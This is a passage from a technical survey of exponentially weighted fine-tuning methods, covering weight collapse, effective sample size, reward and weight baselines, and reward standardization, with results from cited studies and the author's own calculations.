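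Now suppose half of the prompts are easier, so all their rewards are 0.3 higher, and the developer doesn't correct for this. The ESS of the batch falls to 81, because the shift multiplies the weights in the easy groups by about 20 and leaves the 32 harder prompts with only 5% of the weight. A developer who monitored only the ESS within each group would not notice, because it stays at 2.3 when all the weights in a group are multiplied by the same factor (own calculations).

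If each group's weights add up to one, the ESS of a batch is the number of groups times the harmonic mean of the groups' ESS values. Each prompt then has the same total weight, so a few groups with an ESS near 1 cannot dominate the batch.

### What collapse does to a network

When a few examples hold nearly all the weight, the direction of each gradient step depends heavily on which high-reward responses are in the batch. Common optimizers already reduce this variation by averaging gradients over several steps, and smaller steps reduce it further, but neither adds high-reward examples to the dataset.

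Self-normalized weights add a bias. At β = σ/2, for example, most groups of eight contain no response as good as the target's average. Training on more groups of the same size averages out noise but does not remove this bias. Using larger groups reduces it.

Geffner and Domke (2021), in *Empirical Evaluation of Biased Methods for Alpha Divergence Minimization*, observed this kind of failure in a problem with a known answer. They fitted the width of a simple normal distribution to a target using self-normalized weights on 10, 100 or 1,000 samples per step. In 10 dimensions, 100 samples per step were enough to find the right width almost exactly. In 100 dimensions or more, the two largest weights held nearly all of the total at every sample size, and training converged to the wrong width. These weights came from probability ratios, not rewards, but the same formula normalizes both.

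Over several epochs (passes through the data), collapse also makes the model fit the same few responses repeatedly. At β = 0.1, the best of the eight responses has 61% of the weight, which is 4.9 times an equal share. Three epochs then train the model on that response about as much as 15 epochs of ordinary SFT would, as long as the steps are small. At β = 0.05, the equivalent is about 21 epochs (own calculation). The model may memorize the wording of a response, along with any mistakes the scorer missed.

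### Sampling by weight instead of weighting

One way to make steps less noisy is to draw examples with probability proportional to their weights and then weight them equally in the loss. The expected update has the same direction as when each weight is divided by the dataset's total and applied in the loss, but the batch no longer consists mostly of examples with very small weights.

In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 prompts, each with our eight responses, a random batch of 512 responses has an ESS of about 147 at β = 0.1. A batch of 512 drawn by weight contains about 506 different responses, all with equal weight. The dataset as a whole still has an ESS of about 23,000 out of 80,000, because drawing by weight doesn't create more good responses. With only one prompt, a batch of eight drawn by weight would contain about five copies of the best response (own calculations).

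Cetin, Tirinzoni and colleagues (2024) used this remedy in *Simple Ingredients for Offline Reinforcement Learning* to test whether noisy weights explained a real failure. They trained controllers for 15 tasks across four simulated bodies, such as making a humanoid stand, walk or run, using recordings of other agents practising those tasks. Some controllers learned from recordings of their own task, and others from merged recordings of all the tasks for that body, with the rewards recomputed for the task in question. Three of the four merged sets also included recordings of an agent that explored without a task to complete.

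Training on the merged data gave worse results than training on the single-task data, even though the merged data contained all of the single-task data. The table shows the scores of AWAC (advantage-weighted actor-critic), which weights recorded actions by exp(advantage/β) and divides each weight by the sum of the weights in the batch. A score of 100 equals the best performance in the recordings.

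| Body | Data from the same task | Merged data |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 97.2 | 91.1 |
| Humanoid | 70.6 | 18.2 |
| Quadruped | 91.9 | 74.8 |
| Walker | 95.8 | 92.2 |
| Total | 355.5 | 276.4 |

The total fell by 22%, and the humanoid accounts for two thirds of that drop. In one case, training on recordings of standing, walking or running alone taught the humanoid to stand, but training on all three together failed almost completely.

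Weight collapse is a plausible explanation. Merging adds many actions that are useless for the task, so a random batch contains fewer useful ones. If a tenth of the data is relevant, a batch of 512 has about 51 relevant examples, and the weights favour a few of those. Cetin and colleagues measured the bias and variance of AWAC's weighted objective at several batch sizes on the cheetah's running task, averaging over 1,000 random batches at each of several points in training. They cite these measurements to support their expectation that merging increases both bias and variance.

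But the results for TD3+BC count against this explanation, because that method has no exponential weights and still did worse on the merged data, with its total falling from 326.7 to 276.2. TD3+BC adjusts the controller directly towards actions that a second network, the critic, rates highly, while keeping it close to the recorded behaviour.

Cetin and colleagues tested their explanation by building a version of AWAC that samples by weight, called ASAC (advantage-sampled actor-critic). The advantages change as the critic trains, and recomputing all of them at every step would be slow. ASAC therefore stores them in a tree that makes weighted sampling fast, and updates only the advantages of examples in the current batches. This leaves some stored advantages out of date, which brings back a small bias.

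They also tried larger networks, which mattered most. The usual controller network has two layers of 256 units. Using five layers of 1,024 units and a slightly deeper critic raised AWAC's total on the merged data from 276.4 to 355.9, almost exactly its score on the single-task data. The table compares weighting with sampling by weight in large networks. The "modern" design adds shortcut connections and normalization layers.

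| Large network | Weighting (AWAC) | Sampling by weight (ASAC) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple design, 2 critics | 355.9 | 331.3 |
| Simple design, 5 critics | 367.3 | 355.9 |
| Modern design, 2 critics | 359.5 | 347.4 |
| Modern design, 5 critics | 367.5 | 364.9 |

Sampling by weight scored lower in all four cases. Cetin and colleagues conclude that the variance of the weighted objective was not what limited AWAC. They searched over temperatures from 0.1 to 3 and reported the best setting for each task, so the conclusion applies to well-chosen temperatures. A temperature low enough to cause collapse would probably have scored too low to be reported. The totals also come from networks large enough to close the gap, so they are weaker evidence about small ones. Sampling by weight only makes the batches less noisy. If a dataset contains only a handful of good examples, ASAC trains on the same handful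 as AWAC, so comparing the two cannot reveal the problem.

### Weighted cloning against direct value maximization

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, found more evidence that concentrated weights do harm. They trained critics on recorded data, then compared three ways of turning the same critic into a controller. Weighted cloning imitates the recorded actions with exponential weights. Direct value maximization (here DDPG+BC) follows the critic's gradient towards actions the critic rates higher, with a penalty for leaving the recorded behaviour. The third method imitates the data without weights, then samples several actions when the controller is in use and picks the one the critic rates highest.

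The comparison took 15,488 training runs and covered 16 settings, made up of eight simulated environments with two types of critic each. Park and colleagues tuned the temperature or its equivalent separately for each setting and amount of data. Direct maximization matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of the 16 settings. The gap was largest on data from agents that had explored without a task. On one such dataset, for a simulated walker, direct maximization scored 191 and weighted cloning scored 99. The difference was small on several standard benchmarks. On a set of kitchen tasks, for example, direct maximization scored 86 and weighted cloning scored 80.

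Park and colleagues give three possible reasons, only one of which is about the number of effective examples. An example with weight exp(10) counts as much as about 3,000 examples with weight exp(2), so training may use only a small part of the data. They checked this in a maze task with their smallest dataset, which has 100,000 steps. At an inverse temperature of 3, weighted cloning overfitted severely, and its training loss kept falling while its held-out loss rose. This is direct evidence that a low temperature can cause memorization when data is scarce.

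Another reason is that weighted cloning can only mix actions that are in the data, whereas direct maximization can follow the critic's gradient to better actions nearby. This advantage may explain much of the gap, but it does not carry over easily to language models, because it relies on making small changes to an action. An action in these tasks is a list of numbers, such as joint forces, which a controller can adjust slightly, whereas a language model's response is a sequence of discrete tokens.

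The method that picks the best of several sampled actions gives a rough check, because it neither weights examples nor uses the critic's gradient. It scored higher than weighted cloning in nine of the 16 settings, lower in six and the same in one (own count), so the case against weighting is much less clear when the alternative doesn't use the critic's gradient.

The results of Cetin and colleagues don't support Park and colleagues' blanket advice against weighted cloning. On six standard maze tasks, with large modern networks, AWAC scored a total of 424.8, while TD3+BC, a close relative of DDPG+BC, scored 338.4. The critic and the controller learned together in that study, so differences between the critics may have contributed to the gap.

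### Do the weights still matter after long training?

The last reason Park and colleagues give is memorization. Exponential weighting still pushes the controller towards poor actions, so a network flexible enough to fit each example separately can eventually imitate all of them and ignore the weights.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that the effect of weights on image classifiers faded as training continued. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 images of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many new images the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 epochs there was no clear relationship. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of test images, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting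 point.

A classifier that labels every training example correctly can keep lowering its loss by becoming more confident. As its parameters grow, the examples closest to the boundary between the classes come to dominate the loss. Earlier theory had shown that in simple linear networks the boundary ends up as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, so its position depends on where the examples lie, not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) formally explained the effect for deep networks.

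The effect was slow to appear when Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognize whether two sentences have the same meaning. With the more extreme weights, the predictions took over 100 epochs to settle, while developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. A penalty on large parameters (L2 regularization) preserved some of the weights' influence, but dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. Removing examples from one class did change the final predictions, which suggests that discarding poor responses has a more lasting effect than giving them a small weight.

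For a model that generates text, the effect of the weights depends on how many responses each prompt has. If every prompt has only one response, the weighted loss is lowest when the model gives every response a probability of 1, whether its weight is 20 or 0.05. The weights then only determine which responses the model memorizes first. If a prompt has several responses, the model cannot give them all a probability of 1, and the loss is lowest when their probabilities are proportional to their weights. In our example at β = 0.1, a model that memorized the data perfectly would produce the best response 61% of the time.

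The weights affect the model's predictions only where the responses diverge. Once a response differs from all the others, the text so far identifies it, and the model can learn to continue it with certainty regardless of its weight. Eight different responses diverge at no more than seven points, though each may be hundreds of tokens long. Long training on poor responses can therefore teach a model to continue one fluently once it has started, even if the weights make it unlikely to start.

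### Measurements during training

Few of the experiments above report the ESS, but *Mean Flow Policy Optimization* (Dong, Zhang and Cheng, 2026) computes it while training robot controllers with exponential weights. Its algorithm turns random noise into an action in a few steps, and training it requires weighted averages over candidate actions. The algorithm draws candidates from both the current controller and a normal distribution, then combines the two estimates in proportion to their ESS. In a running task, the ESS of the normal distribution's candidates fell steeply when the algorithm had to start from nearly pure noise, while the ESS of the controller's candidates stayed fairly high. The combined estimate was less noisy than either alone.

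*Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models with Intrinsic Exploration* (2025) weights a language model's responses by how uncertain the model was when writing them. It reports an "effective batch size" that falls from 1.04 to 0.98 times the nominal size during training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The name resembles effective sample size (ESS), but this ratio is the average weight, so it can't show whether a few responses dominate. If we rescaled the weights of our eight responses to average 1, the ratio would be exactly 1 at every temperature, although their ESS ranges from 7.7 to 1.3.

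The temperature sweep by Hernandez and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. In a group of eight with four correct responses, lowering the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the ESS only from 5.1 to 4.0. With only one correct response, it falls from 3.4 to 1.0 (own calculations), so the sweep probably included some collapsed groups, especially early in training when the model solved few problems. Accuracy hardly changed over that range, but the rewards were pass/fail, so the response that took nearly all the weight in those groups was always correct.

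## What does subtracting a baseline do?

Weight can concentrate on a few prompts as well as on a few responses, and subtracting a baseline affects how it is spread across prompts. The phrase "subtracting a baseline" can refer to two operations. A reward baseline is subtracted from the reward before the algorithm exponentiates it, which changes how much each prompt counts. A weight baseline is subtracted from the final weight, which usually makes some weights negative and leaves the average update unchanged only if the model being trained generated the responses itself.

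### A reward baseline balances the prompts

Subtracting b(x) inside the exponent is the same as multiplying by a constant:

exp((r − b(x))/β) = exp(−b(x)/β) · exp(r/β)

This constant is the same for all the responses to a prompt, so it cancels from the prompt's target (see the first section) and changes only the prompt's total weight. A single baseline for the whole dataset would multiply every weight by the same number, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate.

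The table shows a hard prompt and an easy one with four responses each, at β = 0.2 (own calculation).

| | Rewards | Weights without a baseline | Weights with each prompt's mean as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1.6, 2.7, 4.5, 7.4 | 0.47, 0.78, 1.28, 2.12 |
| Easy prompt | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 20.1, 33.1, 54.6, 90.0 | 0.47, 0.78, 1.28, 2.12 |
| Easy prompt's share of the total | | 92% | 50% |

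Without a baseline, the worst answer to the easy prompt gets 2.7 times the weight of the best answer to the hard one. Training then mostly teaches the model to repeat whatever it wrote for easy prompts.

If a network could fit every prompt separately, this imbalance wouldn't affect the final model, because each prompt's target is the same either way. Real networks share parameters between prompts, and their training stops early, so prompts with more weight have more influence.

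The imbalance also lowers the effective sample size (ESS), as the previous section showed for one batch. Suppose rewards are normally distributed within each prompt with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the prompts' mean rewards are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2. At β = 0.2, subtracting each prompt's mean reward raises the ESS from 29% to 78% of the number of responses (own calculation).

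### The mean is only approximately the right baseline

For every prompt to have the same average weight, the baseline has to be

b(x) = β · log(average over μ of exp(r/β))

This constant is never below the mean reward. It approaches the mean at high temperatures and the highest available reward at low ones. For the eight responses from the earlier sections, whose mean reward is 0.5, it is 0.52 at β = 1, 0.58 at β = 0.2 and 0.70 at β = 0.05 (own calculation).

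For normally distributed rewards with mean m and standard deviation σ, the constant is m + σ²/(2β). Subtracting only the mean leaves an average weight of exp(σ²/(2β²)), which is larger for prompts with a larger σ. At β = 0.2, the average weight is 1.13 for a prompt with σ = 0.1 and 3.08 for one with σ = 0.3, so the second prompt counts 2.7 times as much as the first (own calculation).

With pass/fail rewards, the mean baseline can reverse the imbalance. The next table gives the average response weight at β = 0.2 for prompts with different success rates (own calculation).

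| Success rate | No baseline | Mean baseline | Exact constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 10% | 15.7 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 50% | 74.7 | 6.1 | 1 |
| 90% | 133.7 | 1.5 | 1 |

Without a baseline, a prompt that the model solves 90% of the time counts 8.5 times as much as one that it solves 10% of the time. Subtracting the mean reward makes the harder prompt count 6.4 times as much as the easier one, and gives the most weight to prompts that the model solves about 19% of the time.

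Extra weight for prompts with widely spread rewards isn't necessarily harmful. If all the responses to a prompt have the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them, so a developer may prefer prompts where the rewards differ. But the amount of extra weight depends on the temperature β, so lowering β also changes the mix of prompts, which the developer may not intend.

Peng and colleagues use the mean as the baseline. Their derivation of advantage-weighted regression includes the normalizing constant Z in the target but omits it from the final training loss. An algorithm that estimates the exact constant from a group of responses in effect self-normalizes the weights within that group, so it doesn't need a separate reward baseline.

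The exact constant also matters in a related method. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) studies policy gradients that learn from another model's responses and penalize departures from a reference model, π_ref. The penalty subtracts β·log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) from each response's reward r. For the best possible model, every response has the same penalized reward, which is β times the logarithm of the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model.

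They prove that the baseline must equal this constant when training reaches the best model. Otherwise the update moves the model away again, unless the algorithm also corrects for the difference between the two models' probabilities for whole responses. The group mean of the penalized rewards meets this condition automatically, but the mean of the raw rewards generally doesn't.

### Evidence from robot control

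Peng and colleagues tested their algorithm without a reward baseline. The full algorithm trains a second network to predict the total future reward (the return) from each state of a simulated robot, and subtracts this prediction from the actual return before exponentiating. States correspond to a language model's prompts. A robot that is running steadily will collect a high return almost whatever it does next, so without a baseline its ordinary actions get more weight than a good recovery from a stumble.

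They compared the algorithm with the older reward-weighted regression, which has no baseline. The table shows average returns over five training runs.

| Task | With a baseline (advantage-weighted) | Without one (reward-weighted) |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker (Walker2d) | 5,813 | 406 |
| Running cheetah | 9,136 | 1,400 |
| One-legged hopper | 3,405 | 605 |
| Four-legged ant | 5,067 | 181 |
| Humanoid | 4,996 | 509 |
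| Lunar lander | 229 | 185 |

We can't attribute the whole gap to the baseline. Advantage-weighted regression also reuses data from earlier versions of the controller, while reward-weighted regression trains only on data from the latest one. The two methods also estimate returns differently.

Peng and colleagues removed one component at a time from their algorithm. Removing the baseline clearly reduced performance, while using simpler return estimates reduced it less. They judged the baseline and the reuse of old data to be the two most important components. Removing the baseline may hurt performance partly because the weights all reach the cap and so become equal.

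Some tasks hardly need a baseline. When Peng and colleagues trained simulated characters to copy recorded movements, reward-weighted regression matched their algorithm on a dog's trot, where both scored 0.86 out of 1, and came close on the dog's two other movements. On a humanoid's cartwheel, it scored 0.03 and their algorithm scored 0.78. They suggest that the humanoid's movements were harder because they were more acrobatic. Another possible reason is that the expected return varies more between states in a cartwheel, where a small error can end in a fall. By the same reasoning, a language model should need a reward baseline most when its prompts differ widely in difficulty.

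### Giving more weight to prompts the model fails

A baseline can also be chosen to give hard prompts more weight. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* trains a model on one expert answer per prompt. The expert answer has a reward of 1, and the baseline is p̂, the share of the current model's own attempts at that prompt that are correct. The model makes two attempts per prompt, so the weight, 1 − p̂, is 0, 0.5 or 1.

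This weight is linear in the reward, so subtracting a baseline from the reward also subtracts from the weight. The weight can never be negative, because a success rate cannot exceed 1. Each prompt has only one training answer, so the baseline changes only how much the prompt counts.

The derivation starts from the policy gradient, where the mean reward is the baseline that minimizes the average squared advantage. It then replaces the model's own correct answers with the expert's. This replacement isn't exact, and the paper calls the result a surrogate. The paper also proves that the average squared gradient is smaller than in ordinary SFT.

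Shrinking the gradient can make it noisier relative to its size. If the model solves a prompt half the time, the weight averages 0.5, and the squared average gradient for that prompt falls to 25% of its SFT value. The average squared gradient falls only to 37.5%, because the estimate from two attempts is random (own calculation from the paper's formula). Any benefit therefore has to come from shifting training between prompts.

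The experiments used 10,000 multiple-choice maths questions and three Qwen3 models. The comparison includes GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common reinforcement learning method that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model size | Before training | SFT | Self-weighted | GRPO |
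|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 22.0 | 24.2 | 24.2 | 36.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 56.4 | 52.2 | 57.4 | 59.4 |
| 4 billion | 69.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 | 71.4 |

Self-weighting also beat SFT by about 5 to 9 percentage points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Its advantage on AIME, a maths competition, comes from very few problems. For example, with 16 tries per problem, the largest model solved 11 of the 30 problems from 2024 after self-weighting and 8 after SFT.

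Since the weights average less than 1, the method might have benefited from a lower learning rate alone. In a control experiment, the smallest model trained with random weights of the same average scored 21.4% on MATH-500 and 15.2% on GPQA-Diamond, compared with 24.0% and 20.7% with the real weights, so the choice of prompts seems to matter. The method needs expert answers and a reliable pass/fail check, and the paper did not test it with graded rewards.

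### Subtracting from the weight itself

Suppose an algorithm subtracts a constant c from every weight for a prompt. The average update then loses c times the average of ∇ log π(y|x). If the current model wrote the responses, that average is zero, and *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the one-line proof:

Σ π(y|x) · ∇ log π(y|x) = Σ ∇π(y|x) = ∇ Σ π(y|x) = ∇ 1 = 0

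The sums run over all possible responses, whose probabilities always add up to one. Subtracting a baseline from the weights therefore leaves the average update unchanged and affects only the noise.

The average of ∇ log π(y|x) over responses from any source other than π is the SFT update, which generally isn't zero. Subtracting a baseline c therefore subtracts c times the SFT update. Le Roux and colleagues describe this as a push away from the source of the data when c is positive and towards it when c is negative.

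If c is no larger than the lowest weight, subtracting it only sharpens the target. For the eight responses at β = 1, subtracting the lowest weight, 0.74, leaves the worst response with no weight. It raises the best response's share from 17% to 28% and the target's average reward from 0.535 to 0.628 (own calculation). If c is larger than the lowest weight, some weights become negative and the loss has no minimum.

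The same problem occurs in image generators. *Reinforcing Diffusion Models by Instantaneous Trajectory Distribution Matching* (Luo, 2026) proves that a baseline shifts the average gradient of these methods whenever the model being trained differs from the model that generated the images. The shift is proportional to the baseline and to the difference between the two models' predictions.

Luo trained several methods on a fixed set of images and measured how well the models followed instructions about objects and their arrangement. The original model scored 0.63. One existing method with negative weights ended at 0.52, and another peaked at 0.75 and then got worse. Luo's method, which uses an extra network to track the source of the images and cancel the shift, reached 0.87. The methods also differ in other ways, so not all of the gap is due to the baseline.

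### How much noise a weight baseline removes

For self-generated responses, we can calculate how many samples a weight baseline saves on the first training step. The derivation below is our own and assumes normally distributed rewards and a single prompt.

Let t = (r − m)/σ be a response's reward in standard deviations above the mean, and let s = σ/β. Apart from a constant factor, the exponential weight is w = exp(s·t). The update that raises expected reward fastest for a given KL divergence makes each response more likely in proportion to t. We treat t as the component of a response's gradient in this direction. We assume the other components are unrelated to the reward and have mean zero and variance one.

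The signal is the average useful push, and the noise is the average squared push in an irrelevant direction:

signal = average of w·t = s·exp(s²/2)

noise = average of w² = exp(2s²)

Dividing the squared signal by the noise gives the squared signal-to-noise ratio per response:

s²·exp(−s²)

This is largest at s = 1, where β = σ. It equals s² times ESS/n, and the previous section showed that ESS/n is exp(−s²). Maximizing the ESS alone would make all the weights equal, which would give the model no information about which responses are better.

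Now subtract the mean weight, exp(s²/2). The signal stays the same because t averages zero. The noise falls to the variance of the weights, exp(2s²) − exp(s²), and the ratio becomes

s²/(exp(s²) − 1)

This ratio rises towards 1, the maximum for any choice of weights, as the temperature increases. It equals 1 when the weights are proportional to t. At high temperatures, the exponential weight minus its mean is nearly proportional to t, so the method becomes an ordinary policy gradient with the mean reward as its baseline.

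The table shows how many responses each version needs, as a multiple of the number needed with ideal weights.

| Temperature | Plain exponential weights | Mean weight subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| β = 10σ | 101 | 1.01 |
| β = 3σ | 10.1 | 1.06 |
| β = σ | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| β = σ/2 | 13.6 | 13.4 |

At high temperatures, plain weights are nearly equal, so most of each update trains the model to imitate its own responses. This part of the update cancels out on average but adds noise, and subtracting the mean weight removes it. At low temperatures, the noise comes from a few very large weights, and subtracting a much smaller mean barely changes them.

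In practice, an algorithm has to estimate the mean weight from the group. Under the same assumptions, this multiplies the number of responses needed by n/(n − 1), an increase of about 14% for groups of eight. At high temperatures, the weights that remain after subtraction are small, so the learning rate may need to be higher. The calculation no longer applies once the model has moved away from the one that generated the responses.

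### Weight baselines in practice

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reasoning for Diffusion LLMs via Distribution Matching Policy Optimization*, tested a weight baseline by training LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model that fills in hidden tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. Their algorithm scales exponential weights to average 1 over the responses to each prompt, then subtracts 1, as *SoftmaxGRPO* does.

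They subtract a baseline because positive weights make every sampled response more likely, including the bad ones. Probabilities must add up to one, so responses missing from a small group become less likely, even if they are better. When the model generates the responses itself, these errors cancel over enough groups, so the problem is mainly noise.

When trained on Sudoku puzzles with small batches, the model didn't improve without subtracting a baseline. It improved with each of three baselines: the constant 1, one that gave larger penalties to low-reward responses, and one that used the current model's own probabilities.

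The test supports the idea that a weight baseline can determine whether training works when each prompt has few responses. But the algorithm reuses each set of responses for several updates, so subtracting the baseline also changes the average update, and the experiment can't separate this effect from the reduction in noise. The final Sudoku score also depended heavily on the starting model: the full method reached 64% from the standard model but only about 25% from two versions with extra training.

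A baseline can help less when the optimizer adapts its step sizes. *Zero Collapse* (2026) studies policy gradients on tasks where the reward suddenly drops to zero beyond a threshold. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate, a baseline made training much more stable. At a learning rate ten times higher, some runs failed even with the baseline. With adaptive step sizes, the baseline made much less difference, and in one comparison all runs kept a high reward with or without it. Developers usually train language models with adaptive optimizers, so they may see smaller gains than the calculation above suggests.

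### The baseline as a control on good and bad examples

Le Roux and colleagues found a different use for the baseline when training on stored responses. Their weights are the raw rewards, +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, so subtracting a baseline from the reward also subtracts it from the weight. With a baseline c, a correct answer has weight 1 − c and an incorrect one −(1 + c).

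If a share p of the answers is correct, the correct answers' share of the total weight, ignoring signs, is

p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 + c))

A baseline of −1 gives incorrect answers no weight, so training becomes filtered imitation. If the baseline is the mean reward, the formula gives 50% whatever the value of p (own calculation).

They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two sets of 50,000 answers to GSM8K problems. In one set, 10% of the answers were correct, and in the other, 50% were. For each set, they varied the baseline so that the correct answers' share of the total weight ranged from 1% to 100%.

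Accuracy on both sets was highest when this share was about 10–20%, and fell markedly above 50%. A third test, on the harder MATH problems, gave a similar optimum. A share of 15% requires a baseline of about −0.2 for the set with few correct answers and 0.7 for the balanced one. The best baseline was therefore well above the mean reward, which is −0.8 for the first set and 0 for the second (own calculation).

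This result depends on a safeguard that reduces the weight of an incorrect answer as the model being trained becomes less likely to produce it than the model that wrote it. Training therefore stops lowering the probability of answers that are already rare. When Le Roux and colleagues used the raw rewards without this safeguard, most of the model's answers were malformed by the end of training.

Without the safeguard, theory favours a lower baseline. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal et al., 2025) proves that training on another model's responses improves the policy if the baseline is below the expected reward, and concludes that such training should emphasize successes more than failures. Cao and colleagues attribute the benefit of a lower baseline to imitation. Lowering the baseline by δ adds δ times the SFT update, which keeps the model close to the responses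 in the data.

In their version, which includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, lowering the baseline also reduces what the data has to cover. Their guarantee for the group mean baseline requires data that covers every policy the training could produce. If the baseline is slightly below the group mean, the model does about as well as any policy that the data covers well. The required gap below the mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of prompts.

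A separate comparison gives modest support for lowering the baseline. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) tested Arnal and colleagues' method against GRPO on seven maths benchmarks. The lower baseline raised average accuracy from 46.4% to 48.4%. Accuracy rose on four benchmarks, including MATH-500, where it went from 70.2% to 79.2%. It fell on the other three, which contain problems from the AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competitions. On AIME 2025, it fell from 18.5% to 14.2%.

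## What does normalizing within a group or a batch change?

A baseline corrects for differences in average reward between prompts, but not for differences in how much rewards vary within a prompt. Standardization changes the rewards before the weights are computed, so it determines how unequal the weights are. Self-normalization rescales the finished weights, which keeps their ratios within each group or batch the same and changes only how much that group or batch counts.

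### Standardization gives each prompt its own temperature

If an algorithm standardizes the rewards within each group, the weight becomes

w = exp((r − m)/(β·σ))

where m and σ are the group's mean and standard deviation. The temperature β now counts standard deviations, and each prompt has a raw-reward temperature of β·σ. For normally distributed rewards, the effective sample size (ESS) is then exp(−1/β²) times the number of responses for every prompt.

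Standardizing over the batch instead gives all prompts the same raw-reward temperature. The table (own calculation, for normally distributed rewards) compares two prompts with different reward spreads, each supplying half of a large batch. The algorithm subtracts each prompt's mean before computing the batch's standard deviation.

| ESS as a share of the responses | Spread 0.05 | Spread 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
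| No standardization, β = 0.1 | 78% | 1.8% |
| Batch standardization, β = 1 | 89% | 15% |
| Group standardization, β = 1 | 37% | 37% |

Batch standardization still protects against a change in the scorer's scale, because multiplying every reward by 100 also multiplies the batch's standard deviation by 100. If rewards vary more among the responses to one prompt than among those to another, that remains true after standardization.

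When an algorithm standardizes rewards over a batch, the result depends on whether it first subtracts each prompt's mean. Suppose rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1 within each prompt, and the prompts' mean rewards have a standard deviation of 0.2. Without the subtraction, the divisor is 0.224 instead of 0.1, and differences between prompts account for 80% of the variance in the exponents (own calculation).

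Group statistics are also noisy. With eight normally distributed rewards, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter, and so is the prompt's temperature. With 512 responses, the typical error is about 3%. In a group of two, the standardized rewards are always +1 and −1, so at β = 1 the better response gets 7.4 times the weight of the other, whether their rewards differ by 0.5 or 0.0001. If the code computes the variance with n − 1 instead of n, the ratio is 4.1 (own calculations).

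### Pass/fail rewards

When rewards are 0 or 1 and the success rate is p, their standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). The standardized gap between a pass and a fail is therefore 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is smallest when half the responses pass. The table shows groups of eight responses at β = 1 (own calculation).

| Correct responses | Standardized gap | Weight ratio, pass to fail | Correct responses' share | ESS |
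|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.02 | 20.6 | 75% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.31 | 10.1 | 77% | 3.3 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 7.4 | 88% | 5.1 |
| 6 | 2.31 | 10.1 | 97% | 6.4 |
| 7 | 3.02 | 20.6 | 99% | 7.1 |

A fixed temperature of 0.5 would give a ratio of 7.4 in every row, and a lone correct response would get 51% of the weight instead of 75%. Standardization therefore gives rare successes more weight. It doesn't equalize the ESS here, because pass/fail rewards are far from normally distributed.

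Standardization also limits how much of a group's total weight one response can receive. In a group of eight, no reward can be more than √7, or 2.65, standard deviations above the mean. At β = 1, one response can therefore receive at most 75% of the weight, as in the first row, whatever the rewards. At β = 0.5, the limit is 98%, which offers little protection against one response dominating.

### When the differences are mostly noise

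If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, group standardization magnifies the small differences between them. Suppose our eight rewards ran from 0.47 to 0.53 instead of from 0.2 to 0.8, with the same relative spacing. At a fixed temperature of 0.1, the best response would get 17% of the weight instead of 61%. After group standardization at β = 1, it would get 39% in both cases.

This is harmful when the small differences come from the scorer's errors. The next table assumes that true quality and scoring error are independent and normally distributed, with an error of 0.05 (own calculation). The gain is how much true quality rises under the target.

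| | Gain, quality spread 0.2 | KL divergence | Gain, quality spread 0.02 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed temperature, β = 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.53 | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| Group standardization, β = 1 | 0.194 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.50 |

With standardization, the model moves equally far from the sampling policy for both prompts, although the second offers almost nothing to learn.

In *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities in SLMs with Reward Guided Dataset Distillation*, for example, a correct answer earns between 1 and 2 points, with more for a shorter answer, and a wrong one earns between −1 and 0. Following the required format adds another point. If all eight responses to a prompt are correct and well formatted, their rewards differ only because of length.

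Suppose those lengths run from 150 to 500 tokens in steps of 50. The rewards then lie between 2.86 and 2.99, on a scale from −1 to 3. After standardization at a temperature of 0.5, the shortest answer gets 45% of the weight and the longest 0.1% (own calculation). A developer may want to favour short answers, but probably not by a ratio of 400 to 1. The teacher model in this study solved 89% of the grade-school maths problems in GSM8K, so many groups must have contained only correct answers.

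The usual safeguard is to add a small constant to the standard deviation. This study uses 10⁻⁸, which prevents division by zero but still lets normalization magnify small reward differences. Adding 0.05 instead would lower the best response's share at β = 1 from 39% to 33% for our original eight rewards, and from 39% to 19% for the compressed ones (own calculation). The constant is in the units of the reward, so the developer has to consider the scorer's typical error when choosing it.

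### Dividing the weights by their sum

Self-normalization over a group gives every prompt a total weight of one. This amounts to estimating the exact constant for each prompt from the group's responses (see the section on baselines).

The estimate causes the bias mentioned in the section on effective sample size. A group with an excellent response has a large sum of weights, so the algorithm divides that response's weight by a larger number than usual. A group without one has a small sum, so its mediocre responses get more weight than they should. On average, training therefore aims at a distribution that is closer to the sampling policy than the exponential target is.

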